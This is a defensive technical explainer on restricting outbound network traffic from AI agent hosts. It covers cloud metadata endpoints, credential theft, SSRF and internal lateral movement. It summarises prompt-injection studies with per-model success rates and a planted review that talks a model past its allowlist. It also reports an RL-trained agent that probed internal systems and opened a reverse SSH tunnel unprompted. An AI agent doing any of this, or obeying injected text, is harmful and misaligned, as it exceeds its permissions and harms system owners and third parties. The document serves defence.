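# Network egress control for AI agent hosts: default-deny policies, metadata endpoints and internal subnet reach

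## Agent hosts and where their outbound traffic can go

Network egress control restricts the connections a computer can open to other computers. Organisations applied it to servers and office machines long before AI agents existed. Agents have made it more important because they turn text into actions, many of which are network requests.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a program the model can call, such as a URL fetcher, a code interpreter or a command shell. The model often runs in its vendor's data centre and sends back only text. The agent host is the machine, virtual machine (VM) or container where the tools run. Egress is the traffic that leaves this host, whether for the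 internet or for another system in the same organisation.

An agent with a shell can contact anything on the network that a person logged in to the same host could contact. When it connects to a database, the connection comes from the host's address, with nothing to show whether a person, a scheduled job or a language model caused it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents also run command-line tools with the user's permissions and execute arbitrary code by design. A URL fetcher can make only web requests, but it makes them from the same host.

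### Addresses, routes and firewalls

An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number written as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 10.20.4.17. CIDR notation describes a block of addresses by the leading bits they share. All addresses in 10.20.0.0/16 have the same first 16 bits, so the block runs from 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.255.255 and holds 65,536 addresses. A /24 block holds 256. The block 0.0.0.0/0 has no shared bits, so it covers every IPv4 address. A subnet is a block that an administrator has set aside within a larger network.

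Three private address ranges, 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16, are used only inside organisations, and the public internet does not carry traffic to them. A private address therefore prevents machines on the internet from connecting directly to a host, but does not protect it from other machines on the same internal network. Link-local addresses, such as those in 169.254.0.0/16, are valid only on the network link to which a machine is directly attached. Cloud providers use these addresses for some of their own services, including the metadata endpoint, where a VM can read its settings and temporary credentials.

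Software usually starts with a name, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into an address. A harmless-looking name can resolve to an internal address, so checking the name does not replace checking the address.

A route specifies the next stop for traffic to a block of destination addresses. In Amazon's cloud (AWS) documentation, *Subnet route tables* describes a local route, included in every table by default, that covers the whole virtual network. Administrators can add other routes, such as one to an internet gateway or to another network connected by peering. If several routes match, the most specific one applies. Because the local route covers every subnet, dividing a network into subnets does not by itself isolate them from one another.

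A firewall provides this separation by allowing or blocking connections according to rules about addresses and ports (a port is a number that identifies a service on a machine). Cloud firewalls are generally stateful, meaning they record each connection they allow and let the replies through automatically. In Microsoft's example from its Azure cloud, a customer who allows outgoing traffic on port 80 doesn't need an incoming rule for the responses.

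A proxy receives a request and makes the onward request itself. An egress proxy does this for outbound traffic, after checking each request against a policy. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, the developer simedw distinguishes a firewall, which determines whether a connection can exist, from a web proxy, which can also examine the hostname, path and content of the traffic.

### An example network

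Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a VM at 10.20.4.17, inside a cloud network that occupies 10.20.0.0/16 and has a route to the internet. Five destinations matter for the VM's outbound traffic.

| Destination | Address | Path from the VM | Use to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | A public address | Internet route | Essential: the model's output comes from here |
| Package mirror | 10.20.8.10 | Local route | Copies of open-source libraries |
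| Internal database | 10.20.12.30 | Local route | None for coding; it holds customer records |
| Metadata endpoint | 169.254.169.254 | Link-local, no route needed | The host's settings and credentials |
| The rest of the internet | Any other public address | Internet route | Occasional documentation |

With no restrictions, the VM can contact all five, as well as any other machine in 10.20.0.0/16 that accepts its connections, any peered network it has a route to, and the DNS resolver. If the agent runs in a container, it may also be able to reach services on the machine running the container, as simedw points out. IPv6 has its own routes and needs its own rules, so a careful IPv4 policy can still leave IPv6 traffic unrestricted. These destinations make up the VM's direct reach, meaning everything the agent host itself can open a connection to.

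A host can connect directly to an ordinary machine only if it has a route, its outbound rules allow the connection, and the destination accepts it. The large cloud providers allow outbound traffic by default. AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic* warns that VMs use a default security group (a firewall attached to individual machines) that allows all outbound traffic, and advises customers to delete the group's outbound rules in case a machine is placed in it by accident. Google Cloud's *Allow egress traffic using a global network firewall policy* describes two implied rules, one allowing all egress and the other denying all ingress. Microsoft's defaults allow outbound traffic to the virtual network and the internet, and allow inbound traffic only from the virtual network and Azure's load balancer. Services built for agents can have the same outbound default. E2B rents out isolated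 environments, called sandboxes, for running agent code, and its *Internet access* states that every sandbox has outbound internet access by default.

Cloud providers differ more in whether the database accepts the connection. Azure's defaults admit traffic from anywhere in the same virtual network. AWS's *Default security groups for your VPCs* describes a narrower default that admits inbound traffic only from members of the same group. On AWS, the agent VM can therefore connect to the database if the administrator left both machines in the default group, but not if the database is in its own group with no rule admitting the VM.

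A rule that denies all outbound traffic may not block the metadata endpoint. Google Cloud always lets a VM contact its metadata server, whatever firewall rules the customer writes, and Azure exempts the endpoint unless a rule names it by a special tag. A customer can therefore deny all outbound traffic in either cloud and still leave a VM able to fetch credentials.

### How unwanted traffic arises

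The best-studied cause is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads as instructions. The text may be in a web page, an email or a file in a code repository. NVIDIA ranks indirect prompt injection, where an adversary plants the text in content the agent will later read, as the primary threat to coding agents.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of this attack in which the user never sees the planted text. The agent automatically fetched a preview of any web address in the conversation, including the page's hidden description, and the user asked only for a summary. In about 89% of 480 runs, the attack made the agent send out sensitive information. That rate is weak evidence about stronger systems, because the agent ran on one small model of 7 billion parameters, with the secret in plain view and almost no system prompt. A more general result is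 that checks on the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the summary looked normal and didn't show what the host had sent.

Malicious code is a separate cause, and it can work without manipulating the model. A coding agent installs packages that strangers wrote, and a package can open connections as soon as it runs. Pirch and colleagues cite a case from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend with "skills" from public marketplaces. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. Skills consist mainly of written directions for the model but can also include programs, so a malicious skill may manipulate the model, run harmful code, or do both.

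Agents can also overstep without an adversary. *Let It Flow* (2025) is the technical report on ROME, a model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning to carry out software tasks. It reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or misconfigured egress controls, but the firewall's timestamps coincided with episodes in their own records in which the agent was calling tools and running code. No task prompt had asked for this activity. In one instance the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection made from inside a network that lets an outside party reach in. The account relies on the developers' own reading of their logs, but it is hard to see what else would explain traffic that rose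 and stopped with the agent's tool calls.

Defences aimed at one of these causes tend to miss the others. Filtering injected instructions does not stop a malicious package, scanning packages does not stop an agent that goes exploring, and training the model better does not affect code that the model installed. But connections from all three causes leave through the same network interface, and a firewall checks their destinations against the same list regardless of why they were made.

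In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) base their case for network enforcement on this independence. They argue that an agent that others can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing the rules on itself. They also include harms that need no attacker, such as an agent oversharing during ordinary work. They acknowledge that a rule about connections can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot prevent it from oversharing with an approved one. One network control therefore covers all three causes only for destinations that the policy forbids.

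Blocking incoming connections to the agent host addresses none of them, because the host opens each connection and a stateful firewall lets the replies through. Poisoned web pages and malicious packages arrive as replies to the host's own requests. The ROME tunnel turned an outgoing connection into a way in, which, according to *Let It Flow*, can "effectively neutralize ingress filtering". Such a tunnel can also survive a later change to the outbound rules, because Microsoft and Google Cloud both apply changed rules only to new connections. Inbound rules are useful on the other machines. For example, the database at 10.20.12.30 can refuse connections from the agent VM, whatever led the agent to attempt them.

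### Three harms and the paths they take

Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* lists data loss, credential theft and internal network scanning as threats that unrestricted outbound traffic makes possible. Defenders benefit from treating them separately because the three use different paths.

A host can leak data if it can send traffic to any destination that an outsider can read. A program does not need to break out of its isolated machine to do this, as Vercel correctly points out, though it sells the sandbox and has an interest in the point. The program only needs to send what it can already read, which on a developer's computer may include source code, access tokens in configuration files, and the keys to other systems.

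An agent can obtain cloud credentials with a request to 169.254.169.254, which never crosses the internet. The damage depends on what the credentials permit. If the VM's role has excessive rights, simedw warns, reading the credentials can quickly amount to control of the whole AWS account. The agent can also reach the internal database by the local route, without using the internet, and could delete or alter records as well as disclose them.

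Removing the example network's internet route would therefore directly stop only the first of these harms. The other two would be less useful to an outsider, who could no longer collect the results, but the agent could still damage the database.

Cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's models in 2026 had the opposite arrangement, with an internal boundary but no external one. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had made a similar disclosure. Anthropic reported that the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. The harm fell on other organisations, and a list of dangers to the host's owner can easily omit harm of this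 kind.

### The comparison with server-side request forgery

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an older, closely related problem in web security. An attacker makes a server send a request from its own network position to a destination the attacker chooses. For example, a website that generates link previews fetches web addresses that visitors submit. If a visitor submits the address of an internal system, such as 10.20.12.30, and the server does not check it, the server fetches that too and may show the result to the visitor, who could not have connected to the system directly.

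An agent with a URL fetcher has the same structure. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) describe how the model interprets a piece of text, selects a tool and fills in its parameters, after which the application makes the request and returns the data through the model. A fetcher that accepts any address is unsafe whoever supplies the address, so in their analysis the model usually does not create the weakness. The model can act as a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its legitimate authority. Lan and colleagues consider this form more powerful than ordinary SSRF because the attacker can use ordinary language and let the model construct the request, without knowing its format.

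*AgentLens* (2026), a study of automated security auditing, found that the web scraper in Aider, a popular coding agent, did not check whether an address was internal or local (CVE-2026-10177). A project file that presented a cloud metadata address as documentation could lead Aider to request it. Aider asked the user to confirm before it fetched the page, but a confirmation prompt is a weak substitute for the missing check when the address comes with a plausible explanation. The researchers validated the flaw by the requests that Aider sent to the endpoint, which show that Aider could reach it but not that credentials were stolen.

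The comparison does not extend to the remedy. The programmer of an ordinary web server can fix SSRF inside the application by making the fetcher resolve each name and reject private and link-local addresses. This works because the attacker can cause requests only through the fetcher. Often the attacker also controls little beyond the address, and cannot choose the protocol or add headers (the labelled fields that accompany a web request).

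Neither constraint applies to an agent with a shell or a code interpreter. Its code can ignore the fetcher and the host's proxy settings and, as simedw notes, open raw network connections. NVIDIA observes that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs but cannot monitor what a subprocess does afterwards. Fixing Aider's scraper would close that route but would not restrict any other program on the machine. Code on the VM at 10.20.4.17 can send any request the network allows, read the reply, and use it to compose the next request.

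## Cloud metadata endpoints and the credentials they return

A program that uses a cloud service must prove its identity. Programmers often stored a permanent key on each machine for this purpose, and anyone who copied the disk or the source code also got the key. Metadata endpoints removed the need for stored keys. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that software can fetch temporary credentials from the endpoint and that AWS replaces them frequently.

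The endpoint also returns ordinary settings, such as the machine's IP address and region. Google Cloud lets customers add their own values and share them with every VM in a project. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* warns that any process able to query the endpoint can read all these values, including any private keys stored there. If someone puts a password in project-wide metadata for one server's startup script, an agent host in the same project can therefore read it.

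### How a role becomes a credential

On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that an administrator can attach to a machine. Google Cloud's equivalent is a service account, and Azure's is a managed identity. Suppose the agent VM in the example network runs on AWS and has a role that lets it read stored build files. The role becomes usable in four steps.

1. The administrator attaches the role to the VM.
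2. AWS creates short-term credentials for the role and makes them available at the metadata endpoint. According to PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023), they consist of an access key, a secret access key and a session token.
3. A program on the VM requests the credentials. AWS's command-line tool and programming libraries do this automatically.
4. The program uses the credentials to sign a request to the storage service, which checks what the role permits.

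Azure issues each token for one named service. According to *How Managed Identities Work Vm* (2026), Azure presents the identity's certificate to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which returns the token. The example token in Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* lasts 3,599 seconds, about an hour.

By default, the request in step 4 can come from outside the VM, because Google's token is a "bearer" token, which anyone who holds it can use. *State of Cloud Security* (2026), by the monitoring company Datadog, notes that cloud providers expose their APIs to the internet by design, so an attacker can use stolen credentials from anywhere unless the customer has restricted them. The credentials expire, but this helps only a little, because an agent that can still reach the endpoint can collect new ones.

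### AWS, Google Cloud and Azure compared

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 address | 169.254.169.254 | 169.254.169.254 | 169.254.169.254 |
| IPv6 address | fd00:ec2::254, if the customer enables it | fd20:ce::254, for IPv6-only VMs | None among the platform addresses Microsoft lists |
| What a request must contain | Version 1: nothing special. Version 2: a session token | The header "Metadata-Flavor: Google" | The header "Metadata: true" |
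| Default | Version 1 still works if no setting excludes it | Header required | Header required; checks on individual programs are off |
| Effect of the customer's network firewall rules | None from security groups | None | Only rules that name the endpoint's tag |

The headers required by Google and Azure guard against accidental or redirected requests. An ordinary link fetcher does not add them, so it gets an error. Microsoft describes its header as a mitigation for SSRF, and Matrixpost's *What is the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS)?* adds that Azure also refuses requests with an X-Forwarded-For header, which proxies use to record the original sender. But the required headers are fixed and publicly known, and AWS found many SSRF flaws that let an attacker set arbitrary headers. AWS argues that its own two-step method is always stronger. It is comparing its product with its competitors',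 but the reasoning is sound because an attacker must read one reply and use it in a second request, which is harder than adding a known header.

Containers can have credential services at other addresses. Amazon's container service, ECS, supplies credentials for individual tasks (a task is a container or a group of them) at 169.254.170.2. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, the Pod Identity agent supplies them at 169.254.170.23 and fd00:ec2::23. Azure has a second platform service, WireServer, at 168.63.129.16, and Microsoft treats the service's contents as privileged. This address is outside the link-local range, so a rule for 169.254.0.0/16 does not cover it.

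### AWS's two versions

Version 1 of AWS's metadata endpoint answers a single GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page, so a link-preview service that doesn't check the URLs it fetches can retrieve credentials from it.

Version 2, which AWS introduced in 2019, requires two requests, described in AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*. The program first sends a PUT request with a header that sets the session's length, from one second to six hours. The endpoint returns a session token, which the program must include in every GET request that follows. If the customer has made version 2 compulsory, a GET request without a valid token returns an error.

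This session token works only on the VM that requested it. It is different from the session token in the role's credentials, which can work anywhere once a program has fetched them.

Version 2 has two other safeguards. It refuses PUT requests that contain an X-Forwarded-For header, and it sets a hop limit, 1 by default, on the reply that carries the token. The hop limit is a counter in each packet that every forwarding device reduces by one, and a device discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. A program running directly on the VM receives the reply before any device reduces the counter. If the VM tries to forward the reply to another machine, the counter reaches zero and the VM discards it.

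AWS designed version 2 of its instance metadata service to protect against four kinds of mistake: misconfigured web application firewalls, open reverse proxies, SSRF flaws, and VMs that act as open routers. In all four, an outsider uses something on the VM as a relay. AWS did not design version 2 to stop a program already running on the VM from retrieving credentials.

Version 2 also adds little protection while version 1 remains available, since an attacker can use version 1 instead. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, a new VM follows its launch settings first, then the account's defaults, then the machine image. If none of them specifies a version, the VM accepts both. An old launch template that permits version 1 therefore overrides a newer account default.

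AWS has gradually restricted version 1 of its metadata service. It made quick-start launches from its web console use version 2 only, and planned the same default for new machine types from mid-2024 (AWS, 2023). Customers can also enforce version 2 across an account, so that any launch permitting version 1 fails. According to AWS, existing VMs that accept version 1 are unaffected, so an organisation must still find and change them.

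### Version 2 against a fetcher, a container and an agent with a shell

Version 2 works well against a fetcher that can send only GET requests. Datadog notes that an SSRF flaw of this kind cannot obtain the session token, and so cannot retrieve the credentials. Requests like those from Aider's web scraper can therefore reach the endpoint but not obtain credentials. The protection is weaker if an agent's web-request tool lets the model choose the request type and headers, because the tool can then send the PUT request, read the token and use it without a shell.

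Whether a container receives the token depends on how it connects to the network. In the simplest arrangement, the VM forwards traffic to the container, which uses up the single hop, so the token never arrives. Latacora tested this on Amazon's container service in *ECS on EC2* (2025), with version 2 required and a hop limit of 1.

| Network mode | How the container connects | Reached the endpoint? | How to block it |
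|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | Through a virtual network inside the VM | No | Hop limit of 1, or a firewall rule on the VM |
| awsvpc | Through its own network interface | Yes | A setting in the ECS agent |
| host | Through the VM's interface | Yes | No method that also keeps the task's own role |

The hop limit stopped the container only in bridge mode. It failed in other modes, including awsvpc, which AWS recommends because it allows finer control over the network. Latacora, a security consultancy, published the code for its test environments, so others can repeat the test.

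Even in bridge mode, the default hop limit may be too high for an agent. AWS's *IMDSv2* states that VMs using the Amazon Linux 2023 image require version 2 but have a hop limit of 2, so that containers can reach the endpoint. A customer who chooses this image for its stricter protocol loses the protection against containers that a limit of 1 provides. An account-level hop limit of 1 overrides the image's setting. The hop limit applies only to the reply to the PUT request, so it has no effect on version 1.

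A container that reaches the endpoint may obtain more than the credentials of the VM's own role. Latacora describes ECScape, an attack in which a container with few permissions used the VM's credentials to impersonate the ECS agent and receive the credentials of every other task on the VM. AWS responded by warning customers that ECS does not isolate tasks from one another on VMs that customers manage themselves. An agent's container should therefore not share a VM with tasks that have powerful roles.

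Version 2 does not stop an agent that runs arbitrary code directly on the VM. Its code can send both requests, and the token reaches it because the response crosses no network hops. The agent may not need to know that the endpoint exists, because AWS's ordinary command-line tool fetches the role's credentials and uses them. When a coding agent overreaches in this way, its activity looks much like its normal work.

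Google's and Azure's headers are no better against such an agent. Google's encrypted version of the endpoint also requires a client certificate, but every process on the VM can read it. Google advises sandboxing any process that should not have access.

### Which firewalls see the traffic

Microsoft's *Azure fabric communication IPs* explains that the hypervisor, the software that runs VMs on a physical machine, intercepts requests to the metadata endpoint and answers them locally. A firewall elsewhere in the network therefore cannot inspect them.

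Most of the rules that customers attach to individual VMs exempt metadata traffic. AWS lists VM metadata and ECS task metadata among the traffic that its security groups do not filter. Latacora reports the same of AWS's subnet-level rules, called network access control lists. Google's exception, described earlier, exists because the Google Cloud metadata server also handles DNS, address assignment and time synchronisation, so blocking it entirely would leave the VM unable to look up names.

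Azure is a partial exception because customers can block its metadata endpoint with a rule that names the AzurePlatformIMDS tag. The rule applies to the whole VM, so it also blocks trusted software that needs the endpoint.

An egress proxy does not block access to the metadata endpoint either, because a program on the agent host can contact the endpoint without using the proxy. If the proxy runs on a cloud VM and accepts link-local destinations, a request for 169.254.169.254 that the agent sends through it will go to the proxy's own metadata endpoint and could return the proxy's credentials, so the proxy should refuse such destinations. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* warns of a similar problem with virtual routers, which can forward packets from elsewhere in the network to their own endpoint, and recommends configuring them to drop those packets.

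On AWS and Google Cloud, operators have to block the metadata endpoint inside the VM, in the container's network, or in the cloud's own settings for the endpoint.

### Remedies and what each one breaks

The most dependable remedy is to give the agent host no role. On AWS, the metadata endpoint then still returns settings but no role credentials, whatever protocol the agent uses. Programs on the host that relied on the role, such as a tool that uploads logs or downloads build files, stop working. If the agent needs those files, a role whose only permission is to read one storage location limits the damage. This limit applies even when the agent misuses the role from the VM itself without sending the credentials anywhere, a case that other remedies miss. Removing the role does not remove passwords in custom metadata, so administrators should keep secrets out of that metadata.

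A program on a Google Cloud VM can request a token with narrower permissions, but by default the token includes every scope (category of access) that the customer specified for the VM. Google also has a setting that enforces narrower scopes, but it applies only to requests that specify particular scopes. Hostile code can omit that parameter and receive the full token, so the effective limit on its access is the service account's own permissions.

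Disabling the endpoint is effective on AWS, where a customer can turn it off for each VM, but any software that needs it then fails, including monitoring agents and programs that fetch the role's credentials. Microsoft warns that blocking the endpoint on Azure's virtual desktop services causes provisioning failures and health-reporting problems. A customer should find out what uses the endpoint before turning it off.

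A firewall inside the VM can be more selective. AWS gives examples for Linux and Windows that allow only some user accounts to reach the endpoint. It suggests listing the permitted accounts instead of the forbidden ones, so that software installed later doesn't get access by accident. The agent must run under a separate account without administrator rights, or it could use a permitted account or delete the rule. The examples cover only the IPv4 address, so a VM with the IPv6 endpoint needs another rule. Linux firewall rules disappear at a restart unless the administrator saves them, which is one reason to probe the endpoint whenever an agent host starts.

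AWS explains that ECS has a setting for containers in awsvpc mode that blocks the VM's credentials but leaves the task's own role available. This mode limits how many tasks a VM can run, because each task needs its own network interface and small VMs support few of them. Latacora gives the example of a machine type that supports two interfaces and so can run only one such task. In host mode, customers must either expose the endpoint or lose the task's role. AWS re:Post, the company's support forum, confirms that customers cannot block access in host mode, so an agent's container should not use that mode.

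Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods on machines called nodes. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* points out that a node needs privileges that its pods usually should not have, such as attaching network interfaces. Workload identity gives a pod its own cloud role, so the administrator can block the node's metadata endpoint without cutting the pod off from cloud services. Pods that relied on the node's role fail until they receive their own. The agent's code can still read the pod's credentials, so the pod's role needs the same strict limits as a VM's.

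*Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) announced the general release of an Azure option that can limit access to the metadata endpoint to particular programs on a VM. A component inside the VM intercepts each request, identifies the program that made it, and signs the request if an allowlist permits that program. In enforcement mode the endpoint rejects unsigned requests, so disabling the component does not give a blocked program access.

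The protocol is off by default. Microsoft recommends starting in an audit mode, which records what enforcement would have blocked, because customers often do not know which of their programs use the endpoint. It also says the standard rules are often too permissive, so an agent host needs a custom allowlist. That list should not include a general-purpose program that the agent can run, such as a Python interpreter. An agent with administrator rights would still be a concern, because the component that signs the requests is on the same VM.

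Customers can also limit where credentials work. A data perimeter is a set of policies that allow a request only if it has valid credentials and comes from a trusted account or network. This could stop an outsider who steals the agent VM's credentials from using them on another network, but the agent itself could still use them from the VM. Perimeters can also block legitimate outside services and staff who work from other networks, so the policies need exceptions for them.

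Datadog found data perimeters at 55% of the AWS customers it studied in 2026, up from 40% in 2025. The figure probably overstates how many have a complete perimeter, because Datadog counted any organisation with at least one relevant condition in one policy. Most applied the conditions to individual storage buckets. Only 2.3% used the main type of policy that covers a whole organisation.

AWS policies can also apply a narrower condition, which rejects role credentials issued by version 1 of the endpoint. Credentials obtained through a simple SSRF attack then become useless, but older software breaks, and an agent that uses version 2 is unaffected.

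### From Capital One to AI workloads

The best-known theft of this kind was at the bank Capital One in 2019. An intruder obtained a role's credentials through a misconfigured web application firewall and used them to copy stored data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* lists the breach among several that used the metadata endpoint, and quotes a letter in which Senator Ron Wyden asked Amazon whether the attacker had used SSRF. AWS released version 2 of its metadata service later that year. The role's permissions mattered as much as the endpoint, because a role without access to the stored data would have been of little use to the intruder.

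Customers adopted version 2 slowly. The same Datadog survey found that 93% of AWS VMs did not require it. Datadog put the share that did at 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that half of VMs required version 2, with a lower share among older ones. Datadog studies its own customers, who may be more careful than average.

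Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* for 2024 reported that the average organisation required version 2 on 47% of its VMs, compared with 32% of all VMs together. The difference implies that organisations with many VMs had lower rates, which suggests that large fleets were slower to change.

Datadog reports that Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages, searches for credentials at the metadata endpoint as well as in files and secret stores. In the 2026 data, 60% of organisations were running at least one package version less than 24 hours old, which leaves little time to discover that a release is malicious. The Hugging Face incident, covered in a later section, also involved node credentials.

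*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs a credential theft from a pod running an AI model on Azure's Kubernetes service. The credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived, without a container escape or a known software vulnerability. A single pod of this kind can hold credentials for the cluster, the software build system and the Azure account. Sharma and Sedai work on Microsoft's security products and do not say how often such thefts occur. A coding agent that installs packages faces the same risk, although the pod in this case was serving a model.

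Those 86 seconds are far shorter than an hour-long token's lifetime, so expiry would not have prevented its use. Detection was also difficult because the malicious request to the metadata endpoint had the same address and headers as a legitimate one, and AI workloads make such requests routinely. An agent host without a role is easier to monitor, because no program on it has a reason to request credentials and any attempt can trigger an alert.

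## Internal subnets, lateral movement and segmentation

Removing the role from an agent host does not change what the host can reach over the network. The example VM can still connect to the internal database, and some internal services accept requests from any client on the network without a password.

### Trust by network position

A service that trusts network position accepts a request based on its source address, without checking who sent it. Organisations have long run internal services this way because it saves money and effort. If only the company's own machines can connect, and they run only software the company chose, a password seems to add little.

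The arrangement fails once something hostile runs inside the network. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues observed that nothing then hinders lateral movement, the spread from one compromised system to others in the same organisation. They recommend that services check the identity and permissions of every caller and not trust any caller because of its network location. This advice is more pressing for agents because the organisation itself puts them inside the perimeter, so an attacker who manipulates one does not have to break in.

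Some widely used software still relies on network location to control access. The documentation for Redis, a database that many applications use as a cache, says it is meant for trusted clients in trusted environments and warns that a single command can delete the whole dataset. Since version 3.2.0, a default installation without a password responds only to programs on its own machine. An administrator who turns this protection off without setting a password gives full access to any host that can connect.

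Ray, a framework that spreads AI workloads over many machines, had no authentication on its dashboard until late 2025. According to *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), anyone with network access to the dashboard could use the cluster. Version 2.52.0 added support for access tokens, but Ray's documentation describes them as a supplement to a controlled network, not a replacement for one.

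The kubelet, the program that manages containers on each Kubernetes node, is more dangerous because its interface can run commands in any container on the node. By default it accepts anonymous requests and authorises all of them, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization*. Many installation tools set stricter values, so an administrator has to check each cluster's settings.

### What an agent host can usually reach

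| Destination | Why the agent host can connect | What an agent could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Databases and caches | The local route covers their subnet | Read, alter or delete records |
| Administration panels | Many accept any internal address | Change settings, create or delete users |
| Kubernetes API server, which controls the cluster | Pods can usually connect to it | Start or delete workloads, with a suitable token |
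| Kubelet | It runs on every node | Run commands in other containers, if it accepts the request |
| Build systems | Coding agents submit code to them | Alter software that other machines install |
| Other sandboxes | Pods share the cluster's network | Read or change another agent's files |
| Services on localhost | They run on the same machine | Use interfaces closed to every other machine |
| Networks joined by peering, a VPN or a private link | An administrator added the connection for another purpose | Contact systems in other accounts, offices or companies |

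A VPN is an encrypted connection that joins two networks over the internet. A private link usually gives access to only one service in another network.

Administrators can easily overlook access between sandboxes. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon service that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for training coding agents. Earlier versions blocked outbound traffic from some pods but did not authenticate incoming requests to run commands in a sandbox. In a live check, an unrelated pod ran commands inside sandboxes that had outbound restrictions. An agent with the same access to the pod that graded its work could have altered its own reward by changing the files there.

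Tool servers are also internal services. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and using them. MCP servers often accept no connections from the internet, but this gives limited protection. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a study of flaws in these servers, assumes an attacker who never contacts the server and only supplies text that the agent reads. The agent then selects the tool and passes it the attacker's values. If the tool builds a web address from one of those values, the attacker can scan the internal network from the tool server, which may have connections that the agent host lacks. Destinations that the agent host can reach only through another service make up its transitive reach.

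### An experiment with an internal administration service

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian measured how readily language models relay requests to an internal service. They built TicketOracle, a web application about concerts with an AI assistant whose only tool sends a GET request to any address the model supplies and returns the reply. An administration service on the same machine can list, create and delete users. For protection, it relies on listening only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which only programs on that machine can reach.

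The attacker in the study is an outsider who can write to the chat and store text about a concert. In four direct scenarios, the attacker gives the assistant an internal address and tries to find open ports, read user records, delete something, or delete something when the service returns an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker plants instructions in a concert review, and an ordinary user later asks about the concert. The researchers tested seven models in April 2026, and the table gives the number of successful attacks in ten trials.

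| Model | Open ports | User records | Deletion | Deletion, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, allowlist in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
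| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the seven models carried out the deletion every time. Their tool could send only GET requests, which web software conventionally reserves for reading, but the administration service also deleted records on a GET request. For a GET-only tool to be read-only, every service it can contact must follow the convention.

The zeros are limited evidence because the researchers used fairly simple prompts and did not refine them against the models that refused. They also ran all ten trials in one conversation, so a model's first answer probably influenced the rest. Even if the trials had been independent, ten failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

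The last column comes from a version of TicketOracle whose system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack. The planted review then falsely claimed that the list now included the internal address, and Llama followed it in all ten trials. Llama had followed it only six times without the list, but the researchers also changed the review's wording between the two versions, so the list may not explain the rise. The result does show that text can get a model to bypass an allowlist that the model itself applies, whereas a firewall compares addresses and never processes the review.

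SSRF works in TicketOracle because the agent sends its requests from inside the application's trust boundary. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that default-deny network rules can therefore remove this access even after an attacker has manipulated the model. They recommend blocking loopback, private and link-local addresses, internal names, metadata endpoints and administration services unless the agent clearly needs them.

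They did not test such rules, however. A firewall elsewhere in the network would not have protected their application, because a request to 127.0.0.1 never leaves the machine. The administration service should have required a login, which they also recommend, or run on a different machine from the agent's tool.

### Address checks inside a fetching tool

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian rank checks in the application's code above network rules. That ranking is reasonable for an assistant whose only tool fetches URLs, but not for an agent with a shell.

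1. The tool reads the web address and rejects any protocol other than HTTP or HTTPS, since some others open files on the local disk.
2. It looks up the name in DNS.
3. It rejects the request if any resulting address is loopback, private, link-local or otherwise reserved.
4. It connects to the address it has just checked, and repeats the whole procedure for every redirect.

OSV's *GHSA-8f4v-xfm9-3244* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that the web-crawling tool in the agent framework PraisonAI accepted any address an agent supplied. Injected text in a crawled page could therefore direct the tool to internal services, metadata endpoints or local files.

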